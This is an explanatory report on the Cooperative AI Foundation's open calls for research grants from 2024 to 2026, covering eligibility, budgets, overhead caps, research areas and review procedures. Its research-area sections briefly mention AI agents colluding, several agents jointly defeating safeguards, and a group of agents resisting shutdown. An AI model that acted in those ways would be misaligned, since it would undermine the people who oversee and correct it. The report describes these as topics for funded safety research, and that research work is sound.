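# The Cooperative AI Foundation's open calls for research proposals: rounds, rules, selection and awards

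## What is the Cooperative AI Foundation, and when has it invited research proposals?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence systems cooperate, or fail to cooperate, with one another and with people. Its website describes its mission as supporting research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. Besides making grants, it runs a summer school, retreats for senior researchers, contests and a fellowship for doctoral students. It is a company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders that many British charities use. It was registered as a charity on 12 December 2022, according to its entry in the Charity Commission's public register, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. By then it had been working for more than a year.

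Nearly all of CAIF's money comes from one donor, a Swiss nonprofit that has changed its name twice. The donor began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million to CAIF in early May 2021, and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A later entry on the same site, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, gives the donor's current name as Macroscopic Ventures.

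The change of name explains why CAIF's annual accounts appear to show two different commitments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* records a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. These are almost certainly the same commitment, because the two sums match at the late-2023 exchange rate of roughly $1.27 to the pound. How it relates to the original $15 million is less clear, but it may be the balance still owing in 2023.

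The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) exists to build the field of cooperative AI, which studies and develops "cooperative intelligence" in advanced AI systems. Its trustees define cooperative intelligence as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation with other AI systems or with people. On *Research Grants 2025*, the web page for its second call, CAIF told applicants that it regards failures between agents with different objectives as the most important, and that it would generally not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one human.

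Suppose two manufacturers each let an AI agent buy the same scarce component, with instructions never to run out. One agent notices that stocks are falling and orders extra. The other sees the large order, infers a shortage and doubles its own. By the evening the supplier has sold out, the price has tripled, and both firms own more parts than they can use. Neither agent malfunctioned or disobeyed, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. Both firms would have done better by sharing the supply, but their agents had no way to make a deal and no reason to trust one. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in its strategy for 2024 that systems that are perfectly safe on their own may still contribute to harm when they interact. It also acknowledged that cooperation between AI systems is sometimes unwelcome (price-fixing would be one example), so it wrote of controlling cooperation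 rather than encouraging it.

Since the end of 2023, CAIF has sought proposals mainly through open calls. These are public invitations with a deadline, unlike grants that a funder arranges directly with a researcher. CAIF has issued three open calls, the last with other organisations.

| Call | Launch | Deadline | Decisions promised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 call | By 8 December 2023 | Four, from January to October 2024, including 28 July | Timed to board meetings | Closed |
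| 2025 call | By 6 December 2024 | 18 January 2025, for pre-proposals | By May 2025 | Closed; CAIF had published awards by July 2025 |
| Second round planned for 2025 | No sign of a launch | None | None | Almost certainly never held |
| 2026 joint call | 11 June 2026 | 8 August 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Closed; no awards on CAIF's blog by late October |

### Grants before the first open call, 2021 to 2023

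CAIF made grants before it had a procedure for inviting proposals. The *Announcements* page on its early website reports a first major grant of $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, under Vincent Conitzer, and another of $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt's work at Oxford. The page is undated, but autumn 2021 is a fair guess because it also mentions a further $3 million that CAIF's own donor committed to the Carnegie Mellon lab in September 2021.

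According to the same page, CAIF was not yet able to accept applications from other researchers, except for smaller grants in highly urgent or otherwise exceptional cases, which they could request through a form. Any other enquiries went to Lewis Hammond, now CAIF's research director.

How people reached CAIF over the next two years is less clear. The charity spent only £91,509 in total in 2022, so it can have spent little on grants. In 2023 it approved awards worth about £1.8 million to researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere. The trustees wrote that they had completely revised the grantmaking process during that year and had put out the first call "under the new system" at the end of it. Their wording allows for an earlier call under an old system, but they describe none. The earlier awards seem more likely to have come from direct contact between researchers and CAIF's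 staff.

### The 2024 call

The first call under the revised process was public by 8 December 2023, when DevelopmentAid, a website that lists funding for development work, posted a notice of it (*Call for Proposals*, 2023). CAIF set four deadlines for the call, spread over the year. The trustees had planned the cycle so that internal reviewers, outside reviewers and a committee would all finish in time for a board meeting, at which CAIF could approve a proposal or ask a promising applicant for revisions.

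According to the trustees, the four deadlines fell between January and October 2024. Only one exact date is known, 28 July, which Vota (2024) gave in *Apply Now*, a notice on the technology-and-development site ICTworks. The trustees had described the deadlines as quarterly, which would put the second in April, but CAIF did not name the month in its later accounts of the year.

All four rounds were over by 6 December 2024, when the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published a review of the year, *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. Requests for revisions to two projects were still pending.

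### The 2025 call, and the second round that did not follow

In that review, CAIF announced that it would cut its rounds from four a year to two, to make time for a longer exchange with the strongest applicants. The terms of the new call were already online, so researchers had about six weeks to prepare. CAIF warned that it would be slower to answer questions between 21 December and 2 January.

The deadline was 18 January 2025 at 23:59 "anywhere on Earth" (AoE), according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Research Grants* page. AoE means the time in the world's last time zone, twelve hours behind Greenwich. Caltech's notice to its staff and students, *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, gave the time as 11:59 p.m. Pacific, which is four hours earlier, so anyone who met that deadline also met the Foundation's.

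Applicants only had to send a pre-proposal, an outline of up to two pages, by that date. CAIF would then invite a small number of them to write full proposals, and it expected to make final decisions by May 2025.

In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published a new batch of grants and identified one as the first in its early-career track. CAIF had introduced that track with the 2025 call, so at least that grant must have come from the January round. Because CAIF did not give the dates of its decisions, it is hard to tell whether it made them in May as planned.

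The second round almost certainly never took place, although CAIF clearly meant to hold one. Its call page referred to the "first grant deadline for 2025", and in July 2025 CAIF said it would soon announce new grant applications. But as of late October 2026, the list of posts on its blog had no announcement of another CAIF research call before the joint one. In late November 2026, the call page still said that the first deadline had passed, and CAIF's list of closed opportunities still gave 18 January 2025 as the deadline for its research grants. This isn't proof, since CAIF may not announce everything on its blog, but it would be very odd for a public call to leave no public trace.

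CAIF seems to have had no open call for research projects for nearly seventeen months, from 18 January 2025 to 11 June 2026. Any explanation is a guess, but CAIF said in December 2024 that it expected a shortage of technical staff time to limit its work through the first half of 2025. Preparations for the joint call may later have taken up whatever time staff had.

### The 2026 joint call

The gap ended with a much larger fund on a narrower subject. On 11 June 2026 CAIF and four partners opened "Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World", which offers up to $10 million for technical research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, deployed by different people and companies, interact. CAIF introduced the partners in its launch notice, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*:

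- Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that funds research in science and technology.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory.
- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British agency that funds research and development.
- Google.org is Google's charitable arm, and the announcement names it as a supporter of the fund.

Schmidt Sciences, whose role is the most clearly defined, manages the call's operations, including applicants' questions, according to the call page (the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*). It also hosts the full research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and presents the call there as part of its own programmes on trustworthy AI and on AI agents.

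Three papers inspired the call, one each from CAIF, Google DeepMind and ARIA. DeepMind's paper is about the possibility that highly capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems rather than as a single machine. ARIA's is about the infrastructure agents would need to make contracts with one another securely and without intermediaries. CAIF's is a 2025 report on risks from interacting agents, including collusion and conflict.

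The partners' announcements do not break the $10 million down by contributor, so it would be a mistake to count the whole sum as CAIF's. A successful project may have one funder or several, and each funder may attach its own conditions.

The call was open for just over eight weeks. Its page advertised two webinars for applicants, at noon on 30 June and at 10 a.m. on 23 July, both US Eastern time.

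CAIF's launch notice gave the closing date as 9 August AoE, but the call page gave it as 8 August at 11:59 p.m. AoE. The earlier date is much better supported. CAIF's list of closed opportunities repeats it, and so does Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the announcement that directed researchers to the application portal. The later date may come from a time-zone conversion, since 11:59 p.m. AoE on 8 August is 12:59 p.m. on 9 August in London, and somebody may have changed the date without removing "AoE". None of these pages records the cut-off that the portal enforced, but an applicant who relied on the launch notice would have risked being a day late.

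The partners promised decisions for autumn 2026. CAIF's blog carried no announcement of awards as of late October.

### What is open in December 2026

All three of CAIF's calls for research projects have closed, and CAIF has not published a date for another. On the 2025 call page, it advises signing up for the newsletter or checking back.

The only upcoming deadline at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is for a different programme, the *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, which accepts applications until 20 December 2026 at 23:59 AoE. CAIF launched the fellowship in autumn 2024 for people who are doing a doctorate in cooperative AI or hope to start one. It gives them budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and access to a community of researchers in the field.

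The fellowship supports a student during a doctorate, while a research grant funds a particular project with its own plan, budget and end date. The two are easy to confuse, partly because PhD students could also apply to the early-career track of the 2025 call. A postdoctoral researcher or an independent team with a stand-alone project cannot use the fellowship as a substitute for the next call.

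## Who could apply, for what work, and for how much?

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply to the 2025 call and the 2026 joint call. The 2025 call was simpler for a person working alone, because CAIF did not require a degree or an institutional affiliation and would consider requests as small as £10,000. The 2026 call offered up to $1 million per project, but it covered a narrower subject and only non-profit organisations could receive the money.

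The 2025 terms below come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's call page. The 2026 terms come from the foundation's page for the joint call, which reproduces an FAQ by Schmidt Sciences.

| Term | 2025 call | 2026 joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Lead applicant | Individual or institution | Non-profit institution or independent researcher; no for-profit leads |
| Smallest request | £10,000 | None stated |
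| Largest request | No fixed limit; £100,000 in the early-career track | $300,000 in Tier 1; $1 million in Tier 2 |
| Length | Up to two years; 12 months in the early-career track | One to two years |
| Start | Within a year of the deadline | None stated |
| Most overhead | 10% of direct costs | 10% of the award, if Schmidt Sciences funds it |
| Payment | Grant; no published schedule | One year at a time from Schmidt Sciences, depending on progress |
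| Subject | At least one of eight research areas | One or more of four research areas |

Only some of the 2024 terms are still available, all from other organisations' listings. DevelopmentAid listed the call as open to individuals worldwide, with a minimum of £10,000 and no stated maximum. Vota gave the same minimum and a 10% cap on overhead. The "GBP 150,000" in the title of Vota's notice was close to the median of CAIF's past grants and was not a limit. CAIF seems to have kept its basic financial rules for 2025 and changed mainly the scope.

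### Terms of the 2025 call

A doctorate or, in many cases, an institutional affiliation could strengthen a proposal. CAIF warned that it might take longer to process applications from unaffiliated people and from applicants in countries with low scores on the Corruption Perceptions Index, where observers think public corruption is widespread. CAIF carried out more extensive checks in those countries.

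CAIF's advisers, affiliates and contractors could apply, and outside reviewers played a large part in assessing their proposals. CAIF's staff and trustees could not apply, according to Caltech's notice. Caltech also required anyone outside its tenured and tenure-track faculty to get approval from the division chair and the vice provost for research before applying.

CAIF set no fixed maximum, but it regularly rejected proposals whose budgets were out of proportion to their expected impact. It also invited applicants to point out where a somewhat larger budget would achieve much more, and it had previously funded both smaller and larger versions of the original proposals.

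Projects had to begin within a year of the deadline, which meant by 18 January 2026. If CAIF made its decisions in May 2025 as planned, successful applicants had about eight months to hire staff and start.

CAIF aimed to pay the full cost of a project, including research salaries, computing, software, travel and publication. It would not pay anyone to teach, and it did not consider applications for travel alone. People could submit several proposals, and CAIF's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* recommended this for anyone with several ideas, because CAIF tended to reject proposals that combined loosely connected projects.

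### The early-career track

Applicants to the 2025 call could tick a box to enter the early-career track. This track limited budgets to £100,000 (about $125,000 at the time) and projects to 12 months, and it required one person to do most of the work.

CAIF expected most of these applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a doctorate, or at a similar career stage without a doctorate. Postdoctoral researchers, PhD students and junior independent researchers could qualify. CAIF was also open to people slightly more junior or senior and judged each case separately.

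The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) seems to have applied the guideline loosely. Sophia Hatz, who received the track's first grant, was an associate professor at Uppsala University, according to CAIF's announcement. Associate professors are usually well past the first few years after a doctorate. Researchers unsure whether they qualified therefore had good reason to ask CAIF before giving up on the track.

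The only difference in assessment was that CAIF considered how far the grant would advance a promising researcher's career, as well as the project's merits and expected impact. Early-career researchers could also apply in the ordinary way, without that extra consideration, and had to do so if they needed a second year or a larger budget.

### Terms of the 2026 joint call

The partners divided the 2026 call into two tiers by budget. Tier 1, up to $300,000, was for exploratory research, pilot studies and focused technical investigations. Tier 2, from $300,000 to $1 million, was for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Applicants could enter either tier or both.

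Projects in both tiers could last one to two years. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Schmidt Sciences describes flexible funding over about three years, but that answer probably came from another of its programmes, so an applicant would have been unwise to rely on it.

Universities, research institutes and other non-profits could lead projects, while companies could take part only as partners.

A lead institution needed 501(c)(3) status, the main form of charitable status under US tax law, or an equivalent, so institutions outside the United States faced another check. Schmidt Sciences pays for NGOSource, an American service, to establish equivalence, and does not accept a finding from any other service. The process can take up to 90 days. A university whose check began on 1 November 2026 might not have a result until 30 January 2027, so it could not safely promise a new employee a January start.

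Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. Each payment after the first depends partly on the university's progress towards the goals in its proposal, which it describes in an annual report. A university might therefore be unable to offer a postdoctoral researcher a multi-year contract. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance for a particular post if the university shows that it must have the money before hiring. It will also consider early payment where local law requires it.

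The call page has no comparable payment rules for the other funders. Applicants could not know in advance which funder would support their project, so they could not be sure of the payment terms.

The partners did not require applicants to have money from another source. Budgets could include PhD students, postdoctoral researchers, existing staff and large equipment. If a foreign institution spent its award on travel to the United States, the award could become subject to US tax withholding, so Schmidt Sciences advised foreign institutions to pay for such trips from other funds where possible. Schmidt Sciences typically leaves intellectual property with the institution that receives the award.

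### An independent researcher in both calls

In January 2025, a researcher with no university post could apply to CAIF in her own name for, say, £60,000 to spend a year studying collusion between AI agents. She did not need to find an institution, though CAIF might have taken longer to process her application. If she was near the start of her career, she could also tick the early-career box.

She could also have applied alone in 2026, but an award would have become final only once she had a fiscal sponsor (an eligible non-profit that receives and manages the money for her) or became affiliated with such an organisation. Setting up a for-profit company would not have helped, because such companies could not lead projects.

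She did not need a sponsor by the deadline, but she had good reasons to approach one early. A sponsor outside the United States might also have needed the 90-day check. Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they handle, and the FAQ does not say whether that fee falls under the cap on overhead. If it does, a 10% fee on a $200,000 award would use up the entire $20,000 allowance.

### How much overhead a budget could hold

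In 2025 CAIF capped overhead at 10% of direct costs, the costs of the project itself. Overhead, or indirect costs, means a host institution's general running costs, such as buildings and administration. An early-career budget of £100,000 could therefore include at most £9,091 of overhead, alongside £90,909 of direct costs. Overhead of £10,000 would have broken the rule, because it is about 11.1% of the remaining £90,000.

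Schmidt Sciences calculated its cap on indirect costs differently in 2026. In its example, a $1 million award can include $100,000 of indirect costs, or 10% of the total.

| Budget | Direct costs | Most overhead | Overhead as a share of direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 under the 2025 rule | £90,909 | £9,091 | 10% |
| $300,000 under the 2026 rule | $270,000 | $30,000 | 11.1% |
| $1 million under the 2026 rule | $900,000 | $100,000 | 11.1% |

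The 2026 overhead cap applied to any project that Schmidt Sciences funded, and the call page gives no figure for other projects. The safest choice was to keep overhead to 10% of direct costs, which satisfies both versions of the rule.

Many universities charge more than 10% for overhead. A university that normally adds 40% would charge £36,364 on direct costs of £90,909. CAIF would pay £9,091 of that, and the university would have to find or waive the other £27,273. Caltech told its researchers to work out with their division how to account for the university's required overhead. Even within the 10% limit, CAIF considered whether applicants had kept overhead to a minimum, according to its *Assessment Criteria*.

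### Research areas in 2025

In 2024 CAIF deliberately made its scope as broad as possible. Vota's notice listed questions as general as whether the special properties of AI systems, such as being easy to copy, affect cooperation. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, which CAIF blamed on its own failure to explain what it wanted. For 2025 it listed eight research areas and required applicants to choose at least one.

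CAIF gave priority to two of these areas. The first was the study of AI capabilities that affect cooperation. Many of these capabilities can serve good or bad ends. For example, an agent that can make a believable commitment can use it to keep a bargain or to back up a threat. CAIF was particularly likely to fund definitions and measurements that distinguish desirable uses from undesirable ones, according to its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)*.

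The other priority was propensities, or what a system tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)* gives vengefulness, spite and attachment to a certain idea of fairness as examples. CAIF wanted tendencies that lead to mutual benefit even when some of the other agents are exploiters, rather than simple generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that always cooperates in this game is easy to exploit, and CAIF thought that few people would deploy one.

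CAIF set a similar condition for research on incentives. According to its *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the methods had to work for agents that pursue their own goals, so CAIF did not expect to fund projects in which agents share rewards or one designer controls them all. In the earlier example of two manufacturers competing for a component, a suitable method would have to help the agents cooperate while each still bought for its own firm.

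Three of the other areas dealt with ways in which groups of agents can cause harm:

- Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as agents helping one another to get round a law. CAIF wanted general results about when it happens, and was unlikely to fund a study that only found a correlation in one setting, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*.
- Research on networks of agents included instability, and failures that strike many agents at once because they share a weakness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties* also covers goals that appear only when agents interact.
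- Security research could examine how several AI systems together defeat safeguards that work on each one separately, an example from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security*.

CAIF also invited proposals for tools that help people cooperate, for instance in climate negotiations, armed conflicts or democratic decisions. This area attracted many unsuitable applications, including proposals to improve healthcare or agriculture with AI. According to CAIF's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the tool had to directly address a conflict of interest between people, and most chatbots and text summarisers did not qualify. The eighth area was information asymmetries and transparency.

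### Research areas in 2026

The research agenda that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners published for the joint call has four parts.

The first is testbeds, simulated environments where researchers can safely watch many advanced agents interact over long periods. These might be virtual marketplaces or workflows that span several organisations, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's launch notice. The partners stressed testbeds most because work on the other three is hard to judge or compare without realistic, repeatable tests.

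The second is the science of agent networks, the study of how a group's behaviour arises from its members. For example, a group might resist being shut down even if no agent in it would do so alone.

The third is infrastructure, such as systems that establish an agent's identity or reputation. The partners wanted researchers to test and strengthen existing systems. They thought replacing those systems was less practical, since a system becomes harder to displace as more people use it.

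The fourth is oversight and control, which includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agent responsible, and slowing or stopping agents when a network becomes unstable.

A proposal could cover several parts, but the partners prioritized depth over breadth. They published no comparison with CAIF's 2025 areas, though most of the matches are fairly clear.

| 2025 area | Closest place in the 2026 call |
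|---|---|
| Capabilities (priority) | Agent networks, if the study covers effects on a whole group |
| Propensities (priority) | Agent networks, on the same condition |
| Incentives for AI agents | Infrastructure; oversight and control |
| AI for human cooperation | Out of scope |
| Collusion | Oversight and control |
| Networks and emergent properties | Agent networks |
| Information asymmetries and transparency | Partly infrastructure, for ways to verify an agent's properties |
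| Multi-agent security | Agent networks; oversight and control |

### What the funders excluded, and why

Neither call funded advocacy. In 2025 CAIF wanted only research proposals, but it invited people with ideas for educational or advocacy projects to contact it separately. The 2026 partners ruled out lobbying, political activity and research aimed at promoting a specific policy or law.

CAIF generally excluded work on aligning one AI system with one person, although that technically involves two agents. It was typically interested in problems involving several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent. It was also less likely to rate a project highly if all the agents in it had the same goal, because it emphasised agents with different objectives. The 2026 partners excluded the safety of individual agents altogether, including defences against malicious instructions hidden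 in web pages. According to CAIF's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, each topic excluded from that call was left out because other programmes already cover it, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical focus.

Commercially valuable work was a poor fit for both calls because companies have their own reasons to pay for it. In 2025 CAIF said it was unlikely to fund research aimed at valuable patents, because such research can usually attract other money. The 2026 partners excluded commercial product development but welcomed open tools, even if someone might later build a product on them.

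The 2026 call had broader exclusions, which would have ruled out some researchers who fitted the 2025 call. It excluded tools for human negotiation and purely philosophical or policy work. It also excluded solutions that depend on one overseer governing every agent, since nobody has that position when rival companies deploy their own agents.

CAIF's rules for research on simple games became much stricter in 2026. In 2025 it accepted experiments with agents that learn by trial and error in simulated settings if applicants could justify applying the results to more advanced systems. In 2026 it excluded studies of a repeated prisoner's dilemma unless they had a credible method for extending their results to groups of advanced agents that communicate in ordinary language, use tools and remember past events.

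## How were proposals judged, and why did the procedure change?

In 2024 CAIF asked every applicant for a full proposal, and a committee that relied on outside researchers recommended which ones to fund. In 2025 it asked for a two-page outline first, planned to invite only the best applicants to continue, and gave its own staff the job of recommending grants. It made these changes because the 2024 procedure had taken a lot of experts' time and produced few grants. In the 2026 joint call, researchers submitted a single application that several funders considered together.

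### The 2024 procedure

CAIF designed its first procedure for speed. It wanted to shorten the wait for a decision and give researchers several chances a year to apply, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees' report for 2024. A full proposal could go through up to six stages:

1. CAIF screened the proposals.
2. Internal reviewers chose which ones to send to outside experts. CAIF's technical staff did this at first, but there were too many applications for them to handle, so CAIF hired contractors to help.
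3. From the third round, committee members checked these choices and could overrule them. CAIF added this stage after its trustees asked for closer oversight.
4. Outside experts, most of them volunteers, reviewed the remaining proposals.
5. The Grantmaking Committee recommended approval or rejection. Its members included CAIF's advisers, who are senior researchers from outside the charity, and other researchers sometimes replaced advisers who were unavailable.
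6. The trustees or CAIF's two executives made the final decision, depending on the size of the grant.

CAIF gave advisers so much influence because it wanted their expertise and wanted to avoid the bias that can arise when very few people make the decisions.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees lowered the threshold above which they decide on grants themselves. In their report for 2023 it was £200,000, and executives decided on smaller grants. In their report for 2024 it was £50,000, and they didn't explain the change. A grant of the median size would now need the trustees' approval. They kept the £200,000 threshold for the foundation's other spending, which suggests that they wanted closer control of grants in particular.

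### What CAIF thought had gone wrong

For 2024, CAIF awarded less than half of its grant budget. Cecilia Elena Tilli, then its associate director for research and grants, explained why in the foundation's December 2024 review.

Most proposals were out of scope, and many of the others did not match CAIF's priorities. Reviewers still spent a lot of time on weak proposals, because CAIF's policy was to advance any proposal it was unsure about. Each of the two committee stages also slowed a round by about a week, and staff had to find members, prepare the meetings and deal with the results.

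Feedback also took a lot of work. CAIF gave detailed comments to many rejected applicants, so reviewers had to write them even for hopeless proposals, and senior staff had to word them carefully. Applicants tended to take any feedback as encouragement, and some resubmitted proposals that CAIF was very unlikely to fund in any form. Several applicants with promising ideas did not resubmit, even though CAIF had encouraged them.

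Tilli also thought CAIF relied too heavily on outsiders to make decisions. CAIF's grants were understandably not their top priority, so their engagement varied. Different people took part in each round, which made it hard for them to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results.

Much of this is credible because CAIF was admitting its own failures. The criticism of outsiders deserves more caution, since it came from a staff member and the remedy gave staff more power. Tilli gave no example of a bad decision by the committee. Such a young field may also have had too few researchers with strong projects, which a better procedure could only partly fix.

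### The 2025 procedure

In 2025, applicants submitted pre-proposals along with details about themselves and estimates of the project's budget and length. Internal and outside reviewers then helped CAIF choose whom to invite to write a full proposal.

The Cooperative AI Foundation planned to give invited applicants detailed comments on both the pre-proposal and the full proposal. Applicants could reply and revise their proposals before the foundation made a final decision. On its call page, the foundation warned that it expected to reject some of the full proposals.

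The main advantage was that applicants received comments while they could still use them. Suppose a researcher planned a good experiment on collusion but had no convincing way to distinguish it from coincidence. In 2024 she might have learned this only when CAIF rejected the proposal, whereas in 2025 she could fix the problem and have reviewers look again. CAIF had some reason to expect this to work, because all three proposals it funded in 2024 had needed changes or conditions.

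CAIF also changed who did what:

| Task | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing proposals for closer review | Internal reviewers; committee members could overrule them from the third round | CAIF, with internal and outside reviewers; advisers checked the shortlist |
| Recommending grants | Grantmaking Committee | CAIF's staff; advisers could add their own recommendations |
| Final decision | Trustees or executives | Trustees or executives |

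The trustees' report for 2024 still describes the Grantmaking Committee as making recommendations, though the report mentions events as late as June 2025. That description may be out of date, although CAIF did plan to keep the committee with less work.

The case for using staff is that the same people take part in every round, know CAIF's strategy and can answer for the results. But this concentrates power among a few people, which CAIF had originally tried to avoid. The risk is greatest for grants below £50,000, where staff recommend proposals and the executives who lead them decide. For these grants, the advisers' right to make their own recommendations is an important outside check.

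### When CAIF's own advisers apply

The new division of work made conflicts of interest more awkward, because the staff who now made recommendations were likely to know any adviser, affiliate or contractor who applied. Outside reviewers therefore mattered more for these applications. CAIF did not tell any applicants who their reviewers were.

CAIF wrote that it would manage conflicts according to its policies, but the call page does not reproduce those policies, so it is unclear whether an adviser who applied had to leave the committee for the whole round or only while it discussed their proposal.

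This is a practical problem in a small field, where the people best qualified to judge proposals are often strong applicants themselves. *Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) lists grants to Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, all of whom are now advisers, according to CAIF's website. Their grants began between 2021 and 2023, and CAIF planned to give some leading researchers official advisory roles in 2024, so it may well be that the grants came before the advisory roles.

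### Was CAIF right to reject more proposals early?

CAIF decided to accept a higher risk of rejecting a good proposal by mistake, even though it was short of good proposals. It expected to save about 40% of the resources it spent on the early stages, while losing very few proposals that deserved to continue. It planned to use the time saved to improve the strongest proposals. CAIF considered increasing the amount of good research it funded more important than avoiding every mistaken rejection.

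To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the early stages take 100 working days, so CAIF saves 40. If helping one promising applicant takes five days, CAIF can help eight in the time saved. If two of them then produce proposals worth funding, the change is worthwhile as long as it loses fewer than two equally good proposals.

The 2024 results give CAIF's argument some support. CAIF had advanced doubtful proposals all year, and out of roughly 350 applications it funded three and asked for revisions to two more. A stricter first stage could therefore have lost at most these five projects. However, wrongly rejecting even one would have meant losing a fifth of them.

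CAIF also argued that it was unlikely to lose an exceptional proposal, because these tend to be easy to identify. This argument is weaker, because CAIF knows only about the exceptional proposals it identified. If reviewers reject a brilliant idea because they misunderstand it, they may never find out.

CAIF probably had better evidence, because committee members could overrule the internal reviewers in the last two rounds of 2024. The number of times they did so would give some idea of how often reviewers rejected proposals that deserved further consideration. The review does not include that number or explain the 40% estimate. CAIF could also have directly estimated how many good pre-proposals it was missing by sending a random sample of the rejected ones for full review.

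A two-page outline also gives reviewers less information, so they might rely more on an applicant's reputation. CAIF partly adjusted for the shorter format by being more tolerant of flaws such as missing technical detail, which had previously been a reason for rejection at internal review.

The loss of feedback is a more serious objection. CAIF did not expect to have time to comment on any proposal it rejected in the first stage. If it did, it planned to favour fairly strong proposals in its priority areas and especially promising early-career researchers. Everyone else would have to guess whether their idea was out of scope, badly explained or just weaker than others. That is hardest on newcomers with no experienced colleagues to ask, and CAIF wants to bring more people into the field.

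Before the deadline, CAIF published guidelines that it said covered most reasons for rejection, and it invited people who were still unsure whether to apply to send a short description of their idea. It is better to tell people that a project is out of scope at this stage, before they spend weeks on a proposal.

The stricter first stage seems sensible, since reviewers can usually see from two pages that a proposal is out of scope. The case for giving no feedback at all is weaker. CAIF had found that comments needed to be detailed to be useful, but if it had given even a standard reason such as "out of scope", which takes little effort, applicants would have known whether to try again.

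As of late October 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no review of the two-stage procedure, so outsiders cannot check whether it produced the expected saving or how many rejections were mistaken.

### The tests that proposals had to pass in 2025

CAIF named five central criteria for 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's assessment page, and published no weights for them.

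The first criterion was impact, meaning how important the results would be for society if the project succeeded. CAIF was most interested in very large-scale benefits, such as those from tools for collective decisions that could serve vast populations. It considered coordination between self-driving vehicles too narrow.

The second was feasibility, meaning whether the problem could be solved at all and whether the applicants had the skills to solve it.

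The third was neglectedness, meaning how likely very similar work was to happen soon without CAIF's money. This differs from the usual academic idea of importance. If several laboratories are racing to solve a problem, the winner may become famous, but a grant to one of them may change little because another would soon find the answer.

CAIF also considered whether a project might cause harm, for instance by contributing to more dangerous AI systems, and whether the applicants had a suitable plan to manage that risk. The last criterion was cost-effectiveness, meaning whether the budget was appropriate for the work.

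CAIF also considered relevance to future AI systems, though this was not a separate criterion. According to Vota's notice, it had been a condition of the 2024 call. CAIF was less interested in research that depended heavily on features of current systems that would probably change, and it was wary of theories with assumptions so restrictive that they would reveal little about real systems.

### The eight considerations in 2026

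The partners in the 2026 call said they would judge each proposal as a whole. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists eight considerations on the call page, again without weights. The matches with 2025 in this table are approximate.

| 2026 consideration | What the funders ask | Closest 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda fit | Does the project address the aims of the agenda? | Fit with a research area |
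| Scientific quality and rigour | Is the work sound, and will its findings apply more widely? | Feasibility; relevance to future systems |
| Potential impact | Would it improve understanding or control of risks from interacting agents? | Impact |
| Philanthropic fit | Why are commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem? | Neglectedness |
| Feasibility and scope | Are the goals ambitious, clear and achievable in time? | Feasibility |
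| Team expertise | Does the team have the skills and enough time? | Feasibility |
| Cost appropriateness | Is the budget reasonable? | Cost-effectiveness |
| Funder-specific considerations | Does a particular funder need extra conditions? | None |

"Philanthropic fit" means that a project needs charitable money because companies have too little reason to pay for it. In the earlier example of two manufacturers whose AI agents bought up a scarce component, either firm might pay for software that stops its own agent from ordering too much. Neither has much reason to pay for a study of how shortages spread through thousands of firms' agents, because its competitors would benefit just as much. The study would therefore fit the call better than the software.

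This test is narrower than neglectedness. If five university groups were already working on that study, it could still have good philanthropic fit, because no company would pay for it. But it would do badly on CAIF's 2025 test, because the work would probably happen anyway. The 2026 funders may consider such overlap when they judge impact, but they did not list it as a separate criterion.

The 2026 list also has no separate criterion for harmful side effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners partly addressed this through the call's scope. Their research agenda excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable without a clear safety purpose, and it requires testbeds to let researchers study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it into the world. A project could meet these rules and still create other risks, which CAIF's 2025 criterion would have covered more directly.

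The two calls also differed on research into current AI systems. In 2025, a detailed study of one current model's behavior might have seemed likely to become outdated too quickly. In 2026, the partners wanted research on today's most advanced agents, so the greater risk was that a study would be too abstract.

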